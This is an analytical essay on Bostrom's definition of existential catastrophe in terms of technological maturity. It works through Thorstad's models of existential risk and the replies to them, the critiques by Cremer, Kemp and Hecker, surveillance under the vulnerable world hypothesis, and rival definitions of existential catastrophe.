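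The rule treats all OK outcomes alike, so a future that barely avoids being dismally flawed counts as much as the best one possible. It is therefore a reasonable guide when a choice mainly affects whether a catastrophe happens, but a poor one when the choice mainly affects how good a safe future would be.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Humanity can never completely rule out extinction. For example, Bostrom suggests that a change in the vacuum of space might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and might destroy the Earth at any moment. Since the worst case is always imminent extinction, maximin implies that everyone should start partying now, which Bostrom finds tempting but implausible.

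### Option value under moral uncertainty

The arithmetic relies on a theory of what is valuable, and Bostrom admits that our present understanding of value may be confused. His second argument starts from this possibility. If we don't know which outcomes would be best for humanity, and perhaps can't imagine them, it is worth preserving our ability to find out and act on what we learn. Economists call the benefit of keeping choices open "option value".

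Suppose a genie could reliably give humanity any future it wished for, and everyone managed to agree on one. Bostrom thinks we would still face a serious existential risk, because we might choose too early and pick a future that looked best but was dismally flawed.

He treats doubts about values much like doubts about facts. Someone who can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion has a reason to stay out. Similarly, suppose an event would reduce biodiversity without affecting any person or other being that matters morally, and we are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. If we are also sure the event would do no good, we have a reason to prevent it.

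Bostrom therefore wants humanity to reach a state that meets four conditions:

- (a) It has far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement, than it has now.
- (b) It is far better at solving problems of global coordination.
- (c) It has far greater technological capabilities and physical resources.
- (d) The process of getting there has not corrupted its values and preferences, and has improved them if possible.

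Conditions (b) and (c) give humanity more options, and (a) helps it predict where those options lead. Without (d), humanity might use these advantages to pursue something worthless.

Technological maturity would provide the capabilities in (c). It would probably also help with (a), since a mature civilisation could enhance human minds or build superintelligent machines. But it guarantees neither (b) nor (d). The argument from option value therefore supports treating maturity as necessary for the best futures, and explains why Bostrom doesn't treat it as sufficient.

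An advantage of this argument is that a person can accept it without adding up lives. However, it counts only against closing off possibilities permanently. A civilisation that paused for ten thousand years to think, and could start again whenever it chose, would keep nearly all its options. By Bostrom's own reckoning, it would also lose very little value if the pause did not make catastrophe more likely.

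### The rocket and the sustainable trajectory

Bostrom's third argument concerns sustainability. People usually try to make the present state of the world more sustainable, but he thinks they should look for a sustainable trajectory instead. He explains the difference with the analogy of a rocket.

A rocket can stay on its launch pad or coast in space for a long time, but in mid-air it is burning fuel and will soon run out. The crew could stay up longer by using just enough fuel to hover, but they would still crash when it ran out. They would do better to burn fuel faster for a while and escape the Earth's gravity. This makes their situation less sustainable in the short term, but it gets them to a position they can sustain.

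On this view, humanity is like a rocket in mid-air. Holding technology at roughly its present level would be like hovering, because we would remain exposed to the dangers we have already created and give up the means of escaping them. Bostrom doesn't conclude that everything should develop as fast as possible. Engineers can calculate how quickly a rocket should burn its fuel, but he says nobody knows how to minimise existential risk.

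The analogy illustrates his position but doesn't prove it. A rocket can't hover forever, but humanity may or may not be able to live safely for a very long time at some level below maturity. The analogy also works only if humanity could remain safe at maturity, as a rocket can in space.

### Whether maturity would be safe

Bostrom thinks the probability of ruination after humanity reaches technological maturity might be low, and perhaps extremely low if humanity gets there with the right arrangements. He also says there is little we can do now to influence what happens after that point.

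One reason is that a civilisation with many self-sustaining colonies in space can survive any disaster confined to a single planet. But a newly mature civilisation would still have little beyond its home planet, so it would gain this protection some time after reaching maturity.

He also argues that a mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. This follows closely from the definition, since a civilisation near the feasible maximum has little left to find. It would be much less likely to be destroyed by an unexpected invention. But it would still face the risks of the technologies it knew about, and it could quickly build almost any feasible weapon.

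His remaining reason is that a mature civilisation would be superintelligent or could consult superintelligent machines. It could foresee more dangers, and its technology would let it act against many of them, though foresight is of little use if nobody can agree on what to do.

Bostrom's answer to the problem of agreement is conditional. If a mature civilisation without a singleton were bound to degenerate, then reaching maturity without one would itself be a flawed realization, so any civilisation that had avoided flawed realization would be able to coordinate. This is logically sound, but it works partly by reclassifying badly coordinated civilisations as cases of flawed realization, which makes subsequent ruination rarer without making maturity any safer.

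He suspects the main remaining danger would come from outside, from hostile aliens or, if our world is a simulation, from whoever is running it.

### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that calculations like Bostrom's depend mostly on the assumption that safety will last. He accepts expected-value reasoning and allows that future lives count as much as present ones, so his objection doesn't depend on different moral assumptions. He challenges a common pair of beliefs, that existential risk is now high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century as fairly typical.

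The simplest model, which Thorstad takes from Toby Ord, supposes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and that humanity has the same chance, r, of going extinct in each one. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one, if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999v if the risk is 0.1 per cent a century.

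Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries. The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r. The gain is

v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r − v(1 − r)/r = fv

If the risk per century, r, is 20 per cent, halving it for this century raises the chance of surviving the century from 80 to 90 per cent. The value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v, a gain of half a century's value. If r is 2 per cent, halving it for this century raises the value from 49v to 49.5v, which is the same gain. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v, because the survivors still face the old risk in every later century.

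Bostrom would not accept that every century is worth the same, since a mature civilisation spreading through space could support far more people as time went on. Thorstad also tests a case in which humanity expands in every direction at a fixed speed, so that the value of a century might grow with the cube of the time elapsed. If v is the value of the present century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would then gain 60.5v at a risk of 20 per cent a century, but about 75 billion v at a risk of 0.02 per cent. Growth therefore makes the gain astronomical only for people who already believe that the risk is low. Reducing the risk in every century at once does not help much either. If every century had the same value and the risk started at 20 per cent, cutting it by 90 per cent forever would gain 45v.

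### If the risk falls later

Thorstad thinks the best way to reconcile high present risk with an enormously valuable future is the "time of perils" hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, humanity faces a few dangerous centuries, after which the risk drops to a very low level and stays there. Bostrom's claim that maturity is safe is one version of it, provided that humanity reaches maturity soon.

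Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, including this one, and let s be the risk in each century afterwards. Once the danger has passed, the future is worth S = v(1 − s)/s. The gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk is

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it is never more than v. The rest comes from a better chance of reaching safety. Take r = 20 per cent, f = 10 per cent, two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, which makes S equal to 999v. The gain during the dangerous period is 0.036v, and the gain afterwards is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 15.98v. The total is about 16v. (A sentence in the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* says 160 for this case, but Thorstad's formula and table both give 16.)

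His results for other cases show how quickly the gain shrinks if safety comes late:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can expect a long life afterwards. It makes sense for that person to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If the danger lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

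Even the lowest risk in the table is much too high for humanity to last as long as Bostrom's estimates assume. To have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of about one in ten million per century, which is two million times lower than 20 per cent. If it reached that level after two dangerous centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain about 160,000v, before allowing for any growth. So a safe maturity can restore very high stakes, but only if it is safer than anything humanity has experienced.

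Thorstad doubts several reasons for expecting such a fall. One is Ord's hope that humanity will acquire civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. But two countries already each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, and even if a country with 5 per cent united with all the others, its government would care about only twenty times as many people. Thorstad thinks this would increase concern about existential risk, but not by nearly enough.

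Settling space would protect people mainly from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Ord estimates the natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the total existential risk at one in six. Thorstad thinks a machine that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with a few Martian colonists too, and that someone could probably carry an engineered disease to Mars. Colonies many light years apart would offer better protection, but he expects them to come too late to keep the dangerous period short.

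The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner models a different route to safety, in which people who grow richer gain less from further consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Under some conditions this drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that consumption causes the risk in the model, while the dangers that worry most people come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could direct one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to divide their resources optimally. A participant in the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected that the result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and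 fast enough.

Artificial intelligence might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because he thinks it would need too much space. But it is very close to Bostrom's argument from superintelligent foresight and coordination, so Thorstad doesn't answer the most important part of Bostrom's case.

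### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's critics mostly accept his algebra. They object that nobody can be certain the risk will stay high, and that even a modest chance of lasting safety would change the result. Suppose someone gives 99 per cent credence to a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, and 1 per cent to a future in which the risk drops after two centuries to one in ten million per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then has an expected gain of about 1,600v, almost all of it from the possibility given 1 per cent credence.

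*X-risk agnosticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for spreading credence over many models in this way. It describes two developments that could make the distant future much safer. People might live so far apart across the stars that no disaster could reach them all, or a safely aligned AI might become much better at preventing attacks than anyone is at launching them. The post calls both possibilities speculative, but criticises Thorstad for being so confident that humanity won't reach the stars within the next few millennia.

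Another post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes state risks from transition risks. People face a state risk, such as nuclear war, for as long as a certain situation lasts, so the chance of disaster accumulates. They face a transition risk only while passing from one situation to another. Superintelligent machines might kill everyone when they first appear, but if humanity survives their arrival, the danger may not come back every century. This supports Bostrom's point about having fewer technologies left to discover, but it gives less reason to expect safety from weapons that remain available afterwards.

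The same post objects to using a single rate of extinction when people don't know the true one. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate at least ten times too high. At 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of survival would be about 37 per cent. Someone who found the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival, which gives about 18 per cent. Averaging the rates first gives only about 0.4 per cent, because it ignores the possibility that the lower rate is the true one. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, which its author called a subjective judgement when a reader asked for the source.

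In a second paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing existential risk far below leading estimates. One error is to ignore how risk accumulates over a long future. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that such corrections are too small to matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that people who escape one disaster will also escape all the others before risk gets that low. The value falls by a factor of 100, which matters little when 10⁵² lives are at stake. A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument now requires that some powerful technology, used well, could remove almost every other risk, and people who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to accept that.

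Replying to a similar objection on the forum, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would often produce astronomical value. But he thinks people who rely on this must also discount that value by many orders of magnitude for other reasons, such as the chance that the future is bad or their moral theory is mistaken. He also warns that a fall in risk with occasional flare-ups would be worth far less than a permanent one. He thinks a permanent fall is such an unusual pattern that, without a positive argument for it, it might not deserve even a one-in-a-billion probability.

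He is right to ask for a positive argument, and Bostrom has one. A civilisation near maturity would have little left to discover, so its risk from new inventions should fall. That reason does not apply to a civilisation still developing towards maturity. Whether the risk from existing inventions would also fall depends on superintelligent foresight and on coordination, and neither side has shown how reliable those would be. It seems too confident to give lasting safety a negligible probability, but also hard to justify 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

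If maturity turned out to be dangerous, a modest civilisation might outlast a mature one. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a century, the modest civilisation would last 999 centuries on average, while a mature one with a risk of 20 per cent would last four. The mature civilisation would still produce more total value if each of its centuries were worth more than about 250 of the modest one's. The 10²⁵ emulated minds that Bostrom estimates a single star could support would easily meet that threshold, but only if those minds are conscious and having more of them makes the world better.

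## The case against defining existential risk by technological maturity

Suppose people live in fair and comfortable societies on Earth for a billion years with roughly today's technology. Under Bostrom's classification, this future is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. His critics take results like this as a sign that he has built his own values into a seemingly neutral account of risk. They also fear that his definition misleads people about which disasters matter and what they may justifiably do to prevent them.

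### Contested values

Some of the criticism comes from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that Bostrom's definition belongs to a "techno-utopian approach" based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

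Transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism support one another. Transhumanists believe that technologically altered people, or minds running on computers, could have much better lives than ours. Total utilitarians want to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who ever exists, so they want as many of these good lives as possible. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the far future. Anyone who accepts all three views will naturally think that humanity must not stop short of technological maturity.

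Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people accept all three. In a survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true, but they argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one small group's theory determine which threats the world prepares for. They think the group already has influence, since several billionaires fund the research and a report by the UN Secretary-General has mentioned existential risk.

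The surveys are not strong enough evidence for the argument. A survey of one association's members shows who joins it, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. Many people who have never heard of utilitarianism might still be dismayed to learn that medicine would never improve again. But those who want a whole field to adopt the definition seem to bear the burden of proof, and they have no survey showing that most people regard a permanent technological plateau as a catastrophe.

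Émile Torres, who wrote the history of existential risk research with Beard, makes a broader criticism, grouping transhumanism, longtermism, effective altruism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Farsight quotes Torres's account of the movements' shared vision, which includes immortality, radical abundance and "a sprawling post-human civilisation among the stars". Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist may, for example, worry about advanced artificial intelligence but have no interest in transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp are more careful. They present the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, much as people speak of capitalism although capitalist countries differ, and say that many publications share only some of its elements.

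Bostrom's definition depends on the judgement that any future without mature technology falls drastically short of what humanity could have had. This is a judgement about value, but a much narrower one than techno-utopianism. Bostrom's estimate for biological humans in space yields an enormous number of lives without any change to human nature, so a person can think maturity very valuable without being a transhumanist. Someone could also reject strong longtermism, which is a view about what we should do, and give priority to people alive now, yet still agree that permanent stagnation would be a terrible loss.

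Cremer and Kemp also overstate what Bostrom counts as success. They write that his definition equates desirable futures with technological maturity, and that it treats anything less than the full exploitation of available matter as failure. But in his scheme a mature civilisation can be a flawed realization, so maturity alone does not make a future desirable. An imperfect future is also not necessarily a failure, because a flawed realization must be dismal.

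Bostrom anticipates the objection that he relies on utilitarianism. Besides loyalty to a shared human project, he mentions people's strong preferences about the future, religious views on which God would object to our destroying his creation, and democratic deliberation, provided that most people would favour reducing existential risk after thinking it over. Cremer and Kemp answer that these reasons show why people with different moral views should care about extinction, but do much less to support the wider concern with an immense, technologically advanced future.

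They seem to be right. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Robert Adams says the shared project includes a more just and peaceful society, scientific and philosophical understanding, the arts, and the lives of our children and grandchildren. Extinction would end all of these. A permanent halt to technology would probably limit science, but people could carry on with nearly everything else on Adams's list.

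In his other reply, Bostrom appeals to moral uncertainty. He argues that someone who is unsure whether a low-technology future would waste most of humanity's potential has some reason to avoid being locked into it. This reply does not require anyone to be a utilitarian, but it can still let utilitarianism determine the conclusion. Suppose someone gives 99 per cent credence to a theory on which only the 10¹⁰ or so people of the present century matter, and 1 per cent to a theory that counts all of Bostrom's 10⁵² possible lives. If we weight the theories by credence and compare lives directly, the second contributes 10⁵⁰ and the first about 10¹⁰. Cremer and Kemp note that the proposed methods for handling moral uncertainty tend to produce this kind of result once people assume very large future populations.

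The argument from option value avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a total. But it applies to every choice we might later regret losing, including the choice to remain as we are. A society that stays at a modest level of technology can usually develop more later, but it can't easily get rid of a dangerous invention once it has released it. Moral uncertainty is therefore a good reason to keep technological maturity possible, but not a good reason to rush towards it.

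### A flourishing society without advanced technology

Cremer and Kemp use the billion-year society to show how far the definition departs from ordinary judgement. Its people live sustainably and equitably but make no major technological progress. No tyrant rules them, and nobody has to be poor. It seems strange to call their history a catastrophe, let alone to put it in the same category as a nuclear war without survivors.

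Two futures in the same category can differ in how bad they are. Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. So he could welcome the flourishing society if the only alternative was extinction. But he also says that the other classes of catastrophe are of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, and by his arithmetic the society's 10¹⁶ lives would be a negligible fraction of the possible 10⁵².

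He considers the society a catastrophe only because its people never go further. He would not object if they were just slow, since he regards even several million years as a brief delay. He is therefore considerably less opposed to modest technology than he first appears.

Such a society also seems unlikely to last a billion years without better technology. Cremer and Kemp report a best guess of between zero and 0.05 per cent for the natural extinction risk per century. At 0.05 per cent, a society would survive for 200,000 years on average, far short of a billion. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore argues that people who gave up further progress would eventually die in a natural disaster.

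Cremer and Kemp say they have seen no convincing analysis to support this. Perhaps people could protect themselves by putting more resources into existing technology, or by developing defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing everything else. That seems possible for the known dangers. But the society would have to remain quite selective about technology for an extraordinarily long time, so this alternative to maturity is less simple than it looks in the example.

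None of this answers the moral objection, because we can stipulate that the society survives. Suppose humanity must choose between this future, guaranteed, and a project that has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a good mature civilisation and a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's maxipok rule favours the project, since the guaranteed future has no chance of an "OK outcome". He calls maxipok only a rule of thumb, so he could make an exception. But his arithmetic also favours the project, because a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵² lives is worth far more than a guaranteed 10¹⁶. Most people would surely refuse the gamble, and it is hard to believe they would be wrong.

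### The mismatch inside Bostrom's paper

The flourishing society exposes a problem in the 2013 paper, however popular or unpopular the society's values are. Apart from extinction, Bostrom's general definition covers only the loss of potential for *desirable* development, so we can't apply it without knowing which developments would be desirable. But he then defines permanent stagnation as humanity surviving without ever reaching technological maturity, and says that extinction and stagnation have "purely descriptive criteria".

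Extinction raises no conflict with the general definition, which includes it outright. Bostrom counts all extinctions, even though he accepts that some might be relatively benign on some theories of value. But stagnation can fall under the general definition only if it destroys desirable potential, and its own definition never mentions desirability, so an outcome could count as stagnation without meeting the general definition.

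| Future | The general definition | The definition of permanent stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| A flourishing low-technology society can never develop further | A catastrophe only if the development it loses would have been much more desirable | A catastrophe |
| People could reach maturity after a few thousand years of work, but every generation freely decides not to | Probably no catastrophe, because nothing has destroyed their potential | A catastrophe |
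| Humanity is stuck, but every route to maturity would have led to a civilisation of machines without consciousness | Probably no catastrophe, because there was little desirable potential to lose | A catastrophe |

One way to reconcile the four classes with the general definition is to use them only to sort risks that already meet it. Bostrom does introduce them as classes "of such risk". On this reading, the flourishing society counts as permanent stagnation only if we have already judged that it loses something drastically better, so the criteria for stagnation are not purely descriptive.

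He could instead keep the descriptive criteria and defend a further claim, that a civilisation which never matures always loses most of its desirable potential. The paper comes close to this. It calls the permanent destruction of humanity's *opportunity* to mature a "prima facie enormous loss", because mature capabilities could plausibly produce outcomes of great value. The words "prima facie" and "plausibly" allow for exceptions, which a definition does not. The focus on opportunity also fits the general definition better, because people who freely decline to develop have not lost theirs.

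Bostrom's description of severity makes the difficulty worse. He classes existential risks as at least "crushing", meaning that they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The people in the flourishing society suffer neither. Their lives might be better than ours, and could count as reduced only by comparison with lives that nobody will ever lead. In 2009 Bostrom was closer to ordinary judgement when he wrote that a permanent global tyranny would be an existential disaster "if it were sufficiently horrible". Under his 2013 definition, a permanent regime that blocks technology does not have to be horrible to count as stagnation.

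The most defensible interpretation is that maturity is an indicator. Failing to reach it usually means losing a great deal, so anything that could make the failure permanent is worth investigating. But deciding whether a particular plateau would be a catastrophe requires a moral argument. This interpretation keeps most of Bostrom's practical advice, but loses the convenience of classifying stagnation without a moral judgement.

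Cremer and Kemp do credit Bostrom with making his commitments visible. Vaguer definitions, in terms of humanity's "potential" or "expected value", can contain the same assumptions without the reader, or even the researcher, noticing. Cremer and Kemp would rather study what could kill people separately from the question of which societies are worth having. When *Democratising Risk* became a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) put this proposal in its opening summary, arguing that any definition based on lost value ties the field to a particular group's values.

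### Disasters that leave maturity within reach

If the loss of the distant future is what makes a catastrophe existential, a disaster can kill billions of people and still leave nearly everything of value intact. In 2009 Bostrom described a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Critics quote this line as evidence of indifference to suffering.

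Bostrom qualifies this line in the next sentence, where he says that an existential catastrophe is different in kind from a mere collapse, but that perhaps we should regard both as "unimaginably bad outcomes". In a note he adds that we would need a theory of value to say how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than an event that killed 99 per cent of people and allowed eventual recovery. So the line describes how a collapse would look in the whole history of humanity, and he does not say that people should feel or act as if a collapse were small.

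In 2013 he was less accommodating, writing dismissively of "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" and worrying that new research money might go to global catastrophes with little or no existential risk. Even on his most conservative estimate of the future, 10¹⁶ lives on Earth alone, an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10¹⁰ lives. That is more than the 7.6 billion people who would die in a disaster that killed 95 per cent of the 8 billion alive today, so the disaster would rank as the lesser evil if humanity were certain to recover completely.

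That example depends mainly on recovery being certain. Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody understands societies or the Earth well enough to say which disasters humanity would recover from. A smaller disaster can also set off a larger one. Suppose governments cooled the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and a nuclear war or solar flare then stopped them from replacing the particles. The warming that the particles had held back would arrive very quickly, on top of the first disaster. Ord allows for such links by treating some catastrophes as "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one.

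This dispute has been sharpest over climate change. Torres opens *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research in the field, that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", in which warming causes further warming until the temperature is out of control, as probably happened on Venus. Bostrom had urged similar perspective in 2009. The Stern Review estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as permanently cutting consumption per person by 5 to 20 per cent. Bostrom called this a huge harm, but compared it with the growth of about 860 per cent in world output per person during the twentieth century.

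Tallinn may be right about the direct route from warming to extinction. But Cremer and Kemp think we should ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, including by making wars, famines and failed responses more likely, rather than whether it is "an existential risk". Even someone who fully accepted Bostrom's values should want to know the answer, because a disaster that killed 95 per cent of people would almost certainly raise the chance of extinction by much more than one in a million.

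For very large disasters, then, the objection is mainly to careless use of the definition. It is stronger for harms that would leave no lasting trace, such as a famine that killed a few million people in a region that later recovered. Bostrom's framework gives those deaths almost no weight beside a tiny change in existential risk. Removing maturity from the definition, so that it covered only extinction, would not change this ranking if its users still added up 10¹⁶ future lives. The objection is therefore really to comparing present deaths with astronomical totals.

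### Dangerous technology and surveillance

By most estimates in the field, the greatest dangers to humanity come from technologies that people have recently invented or may soon invent. The natural response would be to stop inventing them. Cremer and Kemp object that the definition rules this out, because a permanent stop would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, under his definition of existential risks, our chances of avoiding them without technology would be "nil". This is true only because his definition includes failure to develop among those risks.

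In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), Kim Hecker reaches a similar conclusion from political theory, tracing how a concern for survival turns into a demand for technological mastery. Researchers assume that people could in principle prepare for any natural disaster, by deflecting asteroids, building refuges or settling other planets. An asteroid that kills everyone then counts as a failure to prepare, and preparation requires technology. Since new technology is also the greatest source of danger, humanity has to keep developing it while managing the order in which inventions arrive. Hecker sums up the choice as "progress or perish" and argues that it leaves politics and ethics only the auxiliary role of helping technological development go safely.

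Hecker also finds a tension in how Bostrom thinks about human control. If the technological completion conjecture is true, politics and culture make no difference to which important capabilities people eventually obtain, as long as research continues. But Bostrom also recommends "differential technological development", delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Together, these ideas imply that people can choose when a technology arrives but not whether it does. They are consistent, since a delay may be long enough for a defence to arrive first. However, someone who assumes a technology is inevitable will probably put less effort into finding out whether a ban could work.

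Cremer and Kemp think that bans deserve more effort. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to prolong the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 international convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have discouraged further research. The example is useful, but weather modification was never as profitable or as militarily decisive as some of the technologies that worry people most. One treaty that has lasted for decades also can't show that a ban could last for thousands of years, the sort of period the completion conjecture concerns.

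Hecker goes too far in saying that this literature treats the end of technological development as equivalent to existential catastrophe, because development also ends, or nearly ends, when a civilisation reaches maturity. Ethics is also not purely auxiliary for Bostrom, since only a moral judgement can distinguish a good mature civilisation from a flawed realization. But Hecker does identify an important feature of Bostrom's classification, under which no society, however just and happy, counts as humanity's lasting success until its technology is good enough.

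Surveillance raises a different danger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an easily made technology that causes enormous harm and has no effective defence. Nuclear weapons could have been like this, but luckily they require fissile material that is rare and expensive to produce. If someone discovers a black ball, a few malicious people could destroy civilisation unless the authorities can watch everyone. According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom's later work on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" describes a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials monitor the recordings and can send police or drones before a crime happens.

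Cremer and Kemp recognise that some readers treat this as a thought experiment, but note that Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications. They fear that governments would seize powers like these in the name of preventing extinction and then keep them. The United States responded to the threat of nuclear war by giving the president sole authority to launch an attack and by greatly expanding official secrecy, and they doubt that this made the country safer. They also cite a study in which governments that used more emergency provisions during natural disasters had more deaths, after accounting for the size and severity of the disasters. That result is suggestive, though governments might also use extra powers because a response is already going badly.

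In 2013, Bostrom himself doubted that the shortest path to maturity was the best one. He also warned that people could exploit speculative fears to justify aggression, oppressive security services or restrictions on civil liberties, which could easily cause a net increase in existential risk. One remedy he suggested was to keep the total amount of public fear roughly constant, so that people who worried more about existential risks would worry less about, say, the occasional terrorist attack.

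The maturity criterion also gives Bostrom a reason to oppose permanent surveillance that someone concerned only with extinction would lack. A world police state might be very good at keeping people alive, but he notes that monitoring the entire population could lead to permanent stagnation or to flawed realization under a repressive regime, and he counts both as existential catastrophes. The definition therefore makes extreme measures against black balls look worthwhile, but it also makes it look disastrous for those measures to become permanent.

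Cremer and Kemp describe the resulting position as a trap, in which humanity must either develop technologies so dangerous that they require constant surveillance or stop and suffer the catastrophe of never maturing. Bostrom's tolerance of delay provides a way out, at least in theory. Humanity could ban a dangerous line of research for centuries or millennia and lift the ban when it had better defences. Only an irreversible ban on development in general would be a catastrophe by his definition. His definition therefore gives little support to advocates of rapid development, or to people who believe that humanity should permanently give up some major kinds of technology.

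### The unknown maximum

Nobody knows how much a civilisation could eventually do, so nobody can say precisely what it would fail to reach. Cremer and Kemp make a related complaint about existential risk in general. It is unclear how much potential a disaster must destroy before the destruction is "drastic", how sure we must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable the disaster must be before it deserves attention. Two careful researchers can therefore examine the same evidence and disagree about whether something is an existential risk.

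Maturity replaces a vague idea of potential with a level of capability, which helps us judge the futures that people worry about most. We don't need to know the maximum level to see that survivors who had lost the ability to make steel would be far below it. Bostrom makes a comparable point about partly evaluative concepts: we can tell that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy without settling every dispute about what a democracy is.

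The uncertainty becomes serious for the higher estimates. The lives in Bostrom's estimate for emulated minds would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations. In a note, he also mentions a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that a civilisation could perform up to 10¹²¹ irreversible operations if it saved all the matter and energy it could reach, waited until the universe had stopped cooling and then used everything for computing. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they differ by a factor of more than 10⁴².

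A civilisation might fill the reachable universe with happy emulated minds and never be able to improve its methods. It would be mature if the higher figure is unattainable in practice, but permanently stagnant, with less than one part in 10⁴² of the output it might have had, if some unimagined technology could attain that figure. Its inhabitants could not tell which was true from the progress of their research, because ten thousand years without an important discovery might mean either that nothing was left to discover or that they were stuck at a barrier better scientists could have crossed.

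Bostrom could reasonably reply that people today have no practical need to classify such a civilisation, since almost anything we do to avoid extinction or collapse would help us reach either level. But it would be absurd to call that civilisation's history a catastrophe merely because something better turned out to be physically possible. Anyone who agrees is judging the civilisation by the number of its inhabitants and the quality of their lives, and should judge the flourishing society on Earth the same way.

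## How rival definitions judge the same futures

Other philosophers have defined existential catastrophe without mentioning technological maturity, using extinction, lost potential or lost expected value (the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability). An asteroid that killed everyone next year would be an existential catastrophe under all of these definitions. The definitions can differ on futures in which people survive, and sometimes on whether humanity has survived at all.

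### Extinction and irreversible collapse

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) start with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe: "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". Because this is easy to understand, they recommend talking about "extinction risk" whenever that term will do. But they think the definition sometimes picks out the wrong event. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and nobody survives. The eruption is the catastrophe under the extinction definition, even though the worst of the damage came when the regime took power.

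In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that extinction needs a careful definition. Like Bostrom, she counts only premature extinction and does not require humanity's successors to be human. Her improved definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

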